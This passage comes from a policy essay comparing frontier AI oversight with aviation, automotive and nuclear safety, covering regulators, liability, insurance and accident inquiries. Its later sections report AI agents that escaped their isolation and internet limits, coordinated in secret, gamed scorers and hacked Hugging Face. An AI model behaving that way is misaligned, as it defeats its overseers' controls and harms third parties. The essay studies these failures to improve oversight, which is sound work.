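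Comparing headcounts can mislead, because the FAA's safety staff also license pilots and inspect airlines, factories and repair shops, in an industry about a century old. Only a few companies build frontier models. The AI Office's safety unit has more than one official for each of the 30-odd companies that received its letters, while the FAA has fewer officials than there are aviation businesses. Headcounts also don't show whether staff can understand a frontier model or have enough computing power to test one.

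The division of powers between agencies seems a more serious weakness than their headcount. AISI has published some of the most informative tests of frontier models but can't act on what it finds. Kessler's bureau could stop Fable, but he told Congress that assessing such models is CAISI's job. The bureau has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would help it police exports but would not by itself give it the expertise to judge a model. The FAA, by contrast, has both the engineers to investigate a fault and the authority to ground the aircraft. The EU has copied this arrangement on a much smaller scale.

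### The collision near Washington

An agency can fail to act even when it has the staff, information and legal power to do so. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's route crossed the approach to one of the runways and left at most 75 feet between helicopters and landing aircraft.

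The FAA had plenty of warning. After a similar near miss in 2013, it rejected recommendations to move the helicopter route. In 2023 it denied a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport, AP reported from the January 2026 hearing of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which independently investigates such accidents. The FAA also refused to add details of the helicopter routes to pilots' charts, according to CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash*. It had no standard definition of a near miss, so it could not easily compare airports. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the crash "100% preventable".

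This is strong evidence that aviation regulators do not reliably act on what they know. The FAA did not need new powers to act, because it designs the airspace and runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines. This double role may be part of the problem, since the agency would have had to find fault with its own operation. An AI regulator that also had to promote its country's AI industry could face a similar conflict.

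The collision was the deadliest crash on American soil since 2001, in a system that handles millions of flights a year, so it doesn't show that aviation regulators are weak in general. Once the FAA decided to act, it could keep helicopters and jets apart immediately, and it later made the change permanent. A regulator without that power would have had to ask the Army and the airlines to cooperate. The power to stop a product is therefore worth having, but someone outside the regulator needs to notice when the regulator isn't using it.

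### When the companies stopped themselves

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

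OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The Press Trust of India reported that the company ended that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

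These pauses were probably costly, and they count against the view that AI companies never slow down under competitive pressure. They also came at an earlier stage than a grounding, because the companies stopped training and testing that the public had never seen, while the FAA's orders mostly concern aircraft already in service.

But each company decided for itself what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Boeing could not make that decision for the MAX. After grounding the aircraft, the FAA tested Boeing's changes, and American airlines could not put the plane back into service until the agency lifted its order. Outsiders had no comparable way to check that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped, and neither company would have broken a law by resuming early. A grounding also applies to every airline that flies the aircraft, while a company that pauses alone may fall behind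 rivals at home and abroad.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because it or its partners controlled the computers the model ran on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can take down its own download page and publish a repaired version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines and usually doesn't know who has them.

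A car recall depends on each car having a serial number and usually a registered owner, and on each repair leaving one fewer dangerous car on the road. There is no register of who has copies of an open-weight model, and a single surviving copy can produce any number of new ones. Most drivers also want faulty brakes repaired, but if a model's fault is that it helps people carry out cyberattacks, the people most likely to keep the old version are those who want to use it for attacks.

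Regulators can still limit the damage from a dangerous open-weight model after its release. The European Commission could require the developer to withdraw it from the EU market, and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would make it harder to use at scale. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that further training can remove safety controls built into a model, but that controls on the platform running it can survive. Those platform controls don't help when somebody runs the model on a private computer. Export law would probably be even less useful, because the American rules exempt software that has already spread widely.

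Openness has safety benefits because outside researchers can examine the model and find faults that its developer missed. A developer could keep some of these benefits by first offering a model only on its own servers, then publishing the parameters after a period of use. This wouldn't reveal every fault, especially if the people who later downloaded the model used it for different work than the first customers did. But it would let the developer correct the faults that appear early, before publication makes the model impossible to withdraw.

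## Who pays when the product fails?

A firm that expects to pay for damage may test its product for longer, even if no regulator can stop the release. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to compensate. That reason weakens if victims can't prove their case, if the law limits the payment, or if the firm runs out of money.

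### Negligence and strict liability

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and so caused their injury. A defendant can't prove reasonable care just by showing that it followed industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse minimal testing by showing that its rivals test no more. The paper argues that even voluntary AI standards can have legal force, since a court may use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

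Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Suppose a carmaker inspects its brake hoses as well as anyone could, but one hose in a million has a hidden flaw and bursts. The injured driver would lose a negligence claim but win a strict liability claim. A careful firm that is liable only for negligence owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider whether it should sell the product at all. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for that harm.

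Strict liability is weaker when the alleged defect is in the design. Every copy has the same design, so a court can't identify the defect by comparing copies and needs some other standard. American courts often ask whether a safer design was practical, which involves much of the same argument as whether the company took reasonable care. In a case about a frontier model, the victim's lawyers might have to identify a different way of training it that would have prevented the harm, and even the developer may not know of one.

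### What airlines, Boeing and carmakers pay

Passengers on international flights have unusually strong rights to compensation. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay for death or injury in an accident on board, even if it proves that it was careful. The limit on this liability is now 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per passenger, or roughly $200,000. Above the limit, the airline must pay the rest of the proven damage unless it shows that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. The convention also requires countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. An airline that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the aircraft's manufacturer, and victims can usually sue the manufacturer directly.

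The 737 MAX shows how much a faulty design can cost its manufacturer. After the plane's two accidents, Boeing's annual report for 2019 recorded $8.3 billion for concessions to airlines, net of $500 million from insurers. It also estimated $6.3 billion in higher production costs and about $4 billion for suspending and slowly restarting production, for a total of $18.6 billion. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay the relatives of the dead $500 million, less than 3% of that total. The families also reached private settlements, many of them confidential, but most of the $18.6 billion came from the grounding rather than from compensation for the deaths. A regulator's power to stop a product therefore greatly increases what a fault costs the manufacturer. AI developers face lawsuits but little of this added pressure from regulators.

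Carmakers pay for lawsuits and recalls. In 1978 a California jury awarded a boy burned in a Ford Pinto about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Most American states and all EU countries require drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people, but this protects victims of bad driving more than bad design. Car and aircraft manufacturers mostly decide how much product-liability insurance to buy.

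The older industries don't always pay in full. Takata, the Japanese company whose airbags could explode and throw metal at passengers, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and carmakers had to bear much of the cost of replacing tens of millions of its parts. In the US, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 also protects some aircraft makers. It bars most lawsuits over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they are more than 18 years old, unless the aircraft was in scheduled passenger service. For a newly fitted part, the 18 years start when it is installed. The protection doesn't apply if the maker knowingly misled the FAA about a relevant fault, or if the victim was on the ground.

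Congress acted because the industry was shrinking. American firms delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, blaming lawsuits, and resumed after the law passed. Recession and a large stock of used aircraft had also reduced demand, so lawsuits were probably only part of the cause of the decline. The law's 18-year limit would hardly help an AI developer that replaces its models within months, but AI developers could make Cessna's argument about jobs and foreign competition to a sympathetic Congress.

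### The EU treats software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers software however the supplier delivers it, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

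The directive also deals with two features of AI that would otherwise favour the developer:

- The developer holds most of the evidence. A court can order it to disclose what it has, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely.
- The product changes after sale. A manufacturer can't escape by arguing that a defect arose later if it came from a software update or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

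Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for some kinds of harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will owe compensation for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Hugging Face probably could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because it is a company and the agents were under evaluation rather than on sale. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

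A manufacturer may also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can restrict this defence. Such defects should be rare in an airliner with a long record but might be common in a frontier model, in which case the defence would leave victims to bear much of the cost of unknown faults. A court could still reject the defence if it decided that the developer would have found the fault with more testing.

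National laws may differ at first. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that only Hungary had adopted its version of the directive by June 2026. It also says that a substantial update could bring an older product under the new rules. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software and AI in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

A separate EU proposal would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, partly by making it easier to link a company's fault to what its AI did. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so these claims remain under each country's own law. The incidents of 2026 have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, Jahangir (2026) raises the question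 of who is responsible for harm during testing, before any product is on sale. The centrist parties disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### American courts have yet to decide what a model is

In the United States, lawsuits are moving faster than legislation. A San Francisco court has joined 12 suits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, and five of those concern deaths. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists strict liability among its claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed suits in October.

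OpenAI denies liability in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the courts agree, strict product liability won't apply. In a related social media case, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. A California judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, reasoning that the harm came from design features rather than from what other people had posted. Appeals are likely, and Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* calls the case a preview of AI lawsuits, but not a perfect template.

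Victims may find it harder to prove causation than to establish the legal status of software. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributed the death by suicide of a 16-year-old to his misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Investigators can often recover the cracked part that brought down an aircraft, but a court considering a chatbot's influence has to ask what the person would have done without it.

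Congress could settle some of this. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In September, CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that negotiators had been discussing a duty of care for developers and a ban on states enforcing some of their own AI laws. Such a compromise could leave victims better or worse off, depending on whether they could sue under the federal duty and which state laws they lost.

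### Insurers are reluctant

An insurer can make a company safer by charging it less if it takes good precautions or refusing to cover it if its precautions are bad. To set a price, the insurer needs to know roughly how often things go wrong. Aviation insurers have decades of accident records on similar aircraft, while AI insurers have little loss history, and the products they cover keep changing.

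Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from general liability policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few of these exclusions were in wide use yet, and they mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the developers. Some insurers sell special AI policies, but one kind covers only a named model used for its declared purpose, and another excludes systems that the customer can't explain, which would make it nearly useless for a frontier model.

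The developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering warns that a catastrophic AI incident may require more cover than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could provide. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quote the passage. Anthropic also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But OpenAI has had similar trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that it had found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors'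 money instead.

National Law Review compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the risk and later built a market for it. It seems reasonable to expect a similar market for ordinary AI accidents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could speed up its development by ruling quickly on the exclusions insurers have requested and by requiring developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Neither measure would create enough capital to insure a catastrophe.

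### The firm that cannot pay

If an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. But a court can take no more than the firm has, so the firm can expect to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year.

This distorts the firm's decisions about safety. Suppose longer testing would cost it $20 billion a year in lost sales and cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%. The testing would be well worth doing because it would prevent $50 billion a year in expected harm, but it would save the firm only $5 billion a year in expected payments, leaving the firm $15 billion a year worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because the firm already expects to lose everything in the disaster.

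The example overstates what the firm's creditors could recover, because it treats market value as money available to pay them. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but its shares would be worth very little after a catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, put the company's cash at $131 billion, and the share sales raised more than $107 billion in addition. Together these are about 2.4% of $10 trillion. The company has also promised nearly $900 billion to its computing suppliers, who might compete with the victims for the remaining money.

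By the same figures, Anthropic could pay for an accident as expensive as the 737 MAX disaster from its cash and remain in business. Liability could therefore discipline AI developers about as well as it disciplines Boeing, if courts accept the claims and victims can prove them. Developers' ability to pay falls short only for harms larger than any an aircraft or a car can cause.

### Weil's proposal to charge for the disaster in advance

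Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages when an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The award would reflect the larger harm that the developer risked and could never have paid for. Weil would allow such awards without proof of malice or recklessness, apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous AI, and require developers to carry insurance so that they can pay.

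In the example, the firm's expected payments fall $90 billion a year short of the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also causes smaller accidents, each doing $1 billion of damage. The punitive award needed to close the gap depends on how often they happen:

| Smaller accidents | Punitive award per accident |
|---|---|
| Ten a year | $9 billion |
| One a year | $90 billion |
| One every ten years | $900 billion |

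The proposal works well in the first row, where the firm pays often, can afford to, and saves money by removing the weakness. In the last row, a single award would take almost everything the firm has, and there is a fair chance that the catastrophe would come before the first smaller accident. The awards also have to follow accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Otherwise the firm could save money by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil recognises this, and would make the awards largest where the precautions against the small accidents are most like those against the catastrophe.

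The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1993, when it upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But in 2003 it said that few awards above nine times the damages would be constitutional. The $90 billion award in the table is 90 times the damages, so even with a new statute, Weil's plan might require the Court to change its position.

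Causation is a bigger difficulty, because the plaintiff would have to establish it twice. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show that the model made a real difference to an attack that skilled people might have managed alone. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machine, no company would have a log to disclose. The court would then have to estimate how likely the same weakness was to cause a catastrophe, though nobody has observed such a catastrophe. If one expert put the chance at one in ten and another at one in 100,000, their recommended awards would differ 10,000-fold.

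Weil's proposal also depends on somebody having been hurt. Nobody was hurt when the valve stuck at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977, so no injured person could have asked a court to punish the near miss. A developer facing awards of this size would have good reason to keep such events quiet. Even so, the proposal addresses the right problem, because it makes the firm pay while the firm and the courts still exist.

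### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry was the first to face harms too large for any operator to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident. In its current form it works in layers:

1. The operator buys as much private insurance as the market offers, which has been $500 million per site since 2024.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors.
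3. Together these layers provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

In a serious accident, nuclear operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness or work out which supplier was to blame. Kierans and colleagues add that an operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and they would apply the same rule to AI companies whose models are misused. They suggest offering AI developers a liability cap in return for federal certification of their safety practices.

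A similar pool would pay victims of a large but survivable AI accident faster than ordinary lawsuits do. If five developers each promised $50 billion, the pool would total $250 billion. Victims could claim without proving whose model had harmed them, as long as they could show it came from one of the five. They would still have to show that an AI system had caused the harm, and the cause would usually be less obvious than when a reactor releases radiation over a town.

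For the $10 trillion disaster, the pool would cover 2.5% of the damage and could make the disaster more likely. Without a cap, the firm in the example expects to pay $10 billion a year. With its share capped at $50 billion, it expects to pay $500 million a year for its own disasters, a twentieth as much, so it has even less reason to spend money on preventing them. Its payments for other firms' accidents don't depend on how careful it is. The certification that Kierans and colleagues attach to the cap would have to make up for the weaker incentive, and nobody yet has a standard for certifying a model's behaviour.

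Removing the cap on liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay either. Japan set no limit on the liability of Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, but required it to hold only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation after the 2011 accident passed 10 trillion yen, and Tepco survived only because the state advanced it the money and took control of the company. If an AI disaster happened in one country, its government could do the same, leaving taxpayers to bear the financial risk.

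If an irrecoverable failure destroys the institutions that would pay compensation, no fund or government can compensate the victims. Money could then affect the outcome only if the developer had to pay beforehand, through Weil's awards or a yearly charge based on the estimated risk. Insurance premiums would be too low, because insurers can also go bankrupt and would charge only for the part of the loss they could pay. A yearly charge requires no trial after the disaster, but someone must still estimate the risk to set it. In the example, the right charge is $90 billion a year if the chance of disaster is 1%, and $9 billion if it is 0.1%. Regulators can't determine from current evaluations which of those probabilities is closer.

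## Who investigates failures, and who learns from them?

A court hearing a liability claim has to decide who pays. It may never find out why the product failed, and many cases settle before anyone tries. Aviation therefore has a separate kind of inquiry to prevent future accidents. Nobody is required to hold such an inquiry for frontier AI, although the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a small, voluntary one.

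### How an air-accident inquiry works

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, because the department includes the FAA and investigators may have to criticise the FAA. A major inquiry runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they don't depend on the goodwill of the airline or the manufacturer.
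2. The board invites organisations with useful expertise to join as parties. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA always takes part. They supply engineers who work under the board's lead investigator. They may not send lawyers or insurers, or release findings without permission.
3. Specialist groups establish the facts, which the board publishes.
4. The board's own staff analyse the facts. The parties can submit their views but don't write the conclusions. The board members then adopt a report that gives the probable cause.
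5. The board makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply to those it receives within 90 days, but the board can't force anyone to comply.

The manufacturer knows the most about the aircraft but also has a lot to lose from the findings. In 2024, Boeing, without permission, gave reporters details of the inquiry into the Alaska Airlines panel blowout. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to information from the inquiry. It could do this without jeopardizing its work because it could still subpoena whatever it needed from the company.

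American law also keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, so the board can name a cause without deciding who pays. The protection is partial because lawyers can still use much of the factual material.

International rules extend this system to crashes abroad. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the crash happened leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the companies involved. The investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident was highly likely but did not happen.

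Even a prompt inquiry can finish too late to prevent the next accident. Indonesian investigators issued a preliminary report 30 days after the first 737 MAX crash and a final report after almost a year, and the second crash happened between the two. An inquiry reduces danger only if somebody with the power to act uses its early findings. The NTSB can't ground an aircraft itself, and neither can most of its counterparts abroad.

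### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

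- A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
- NASA's analysts remove the names and other identifying details, then add the account to a public database. They alert the FAA or the industry if it reveals an urgent hazard.
- If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

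NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of the scheme. Reporting a hazard also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and the FAA neglected warnings before the 2025 collision near Washington. But a single report can be enough to reveal a confusing instruction.

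### Most car crashes get no such inquiry

American police record about six million car crashes a year, and roughly 40,000 people die in them. The NTSB investigates only a handful of these crashes in depth. In most cases, a police officer fills in a form and tries to establish who broke the law. The road-safety regulator looks for patterns in crash statistics and drivers' complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

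This division of labour makes sense because a full inquiry into every collision would cost a great deal and mostly turn up the familiar causes of speeding, drink and distraction. AI developers will also need both methods: statistics when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice, and a separate inquiry when hundreds of agents attack a company.

The NTSB has investigated several crashes that involved automated driving. Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham University Business School, uses them in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021) to argue for similar inquiries into AI. Blade runners are the film detectives who hunt down rogue androids, and "tin kickers" is slang for air-crash investigators. The detectives look for one culprit, punish it for breaking a rule and work in secret. Crash investigators study the whole system, including managers and regulators. They ask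 why a strange decision made sense to the people who made it, involve everyone with relevant knowledge, and keep control of the findings.

Macrae admits that companies may ignore the results. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016. After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber promised a safety management system within five years. Its partner Volvo expected to deploy self-driving cars on a large scale in about the same time. Macrae takes these cases as a reason to build the system early. They also suggest that a regulator must have the power to turn a recommendation into an order.

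### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each AI agent had its own task and was supposed to work separately, without internet access, but the agents got round both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

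About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents |
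| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused. It repairs the system, unknowingly wipes the message board, and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
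| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security alerts and then to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to analyse the log because it was full of attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

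Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The FAA had a similar gap in its understanding of MCAS on the 737 MAX.

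### What the two inquiries found

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to several causes. The agents had learned in training to cheat for higher scores, and they kept going when a task looked impossible. Some had also learned to cooperate with other agents. They apparently did so even when they should have worked alone, and then took on each other's goals. During one training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating became more common, and the training rewarded it.

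There is good evidence that impossible tasks played a role in the incident. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. On those figures, an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

Most agents had already worked out the answer to their task without doing the hacking, but they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. This difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers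 better would not stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the grading.

The outside inquiry had several strengths. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and read transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back. They published within a month of agreeing the terms, while a large air-accident inquiry often takes more than a year.

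It lacked most of the powers of an accident board, however:

- OpenAI agreed to seven questions in advance. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, so the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside the inquiry.
- The investigators could request data but could not collect it themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report explains otherwise, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.
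- The investigators did not examine whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in went, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether its planned repairs would work.

Their experience shows why investigators need to choose their own evidence. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. These transcripts greatly changed their understanding. For example, they had thought one word in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

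METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but admits it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, a worry the NTSB doesn't have because it can investigate without an invitation. This affected some of METR's decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post about the inquiry on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's and editorial independence, required by law if companies would not offer them. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

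Calvin's complaint seems right to us. The investigators explained a good deal about what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's own explanation of why a warning in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. An accident board would have made that question central to its investigation.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. An office spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

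The threshold is high partly because legislators raised it. Their changes to the bill included limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to draw out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to test hacking, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far beyond the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

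Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI notified EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Other companies might therefore repeat a fault that a regulator already knows about.

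GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, and show that they had fixed the fault. GovAI also wants to test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

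The US government moved in this direction in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sets out two definitions from them:

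- A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator has set on its task or the means of human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker's instructions were the main cause.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

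Under these definitions, OpenAI probably had a control incident in late May, when its agents used the internet without permission. A company following the practices would have shared the incident with the government about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone first has to recognise that an event fits the definition, and OpenAI says its staff did not understand the wider significance at the time.

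Companies following the practices would also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The table compares the practices with the rules in force.

| | Is reporting compulsory? | Does it cover near misses? | Is there an independent investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
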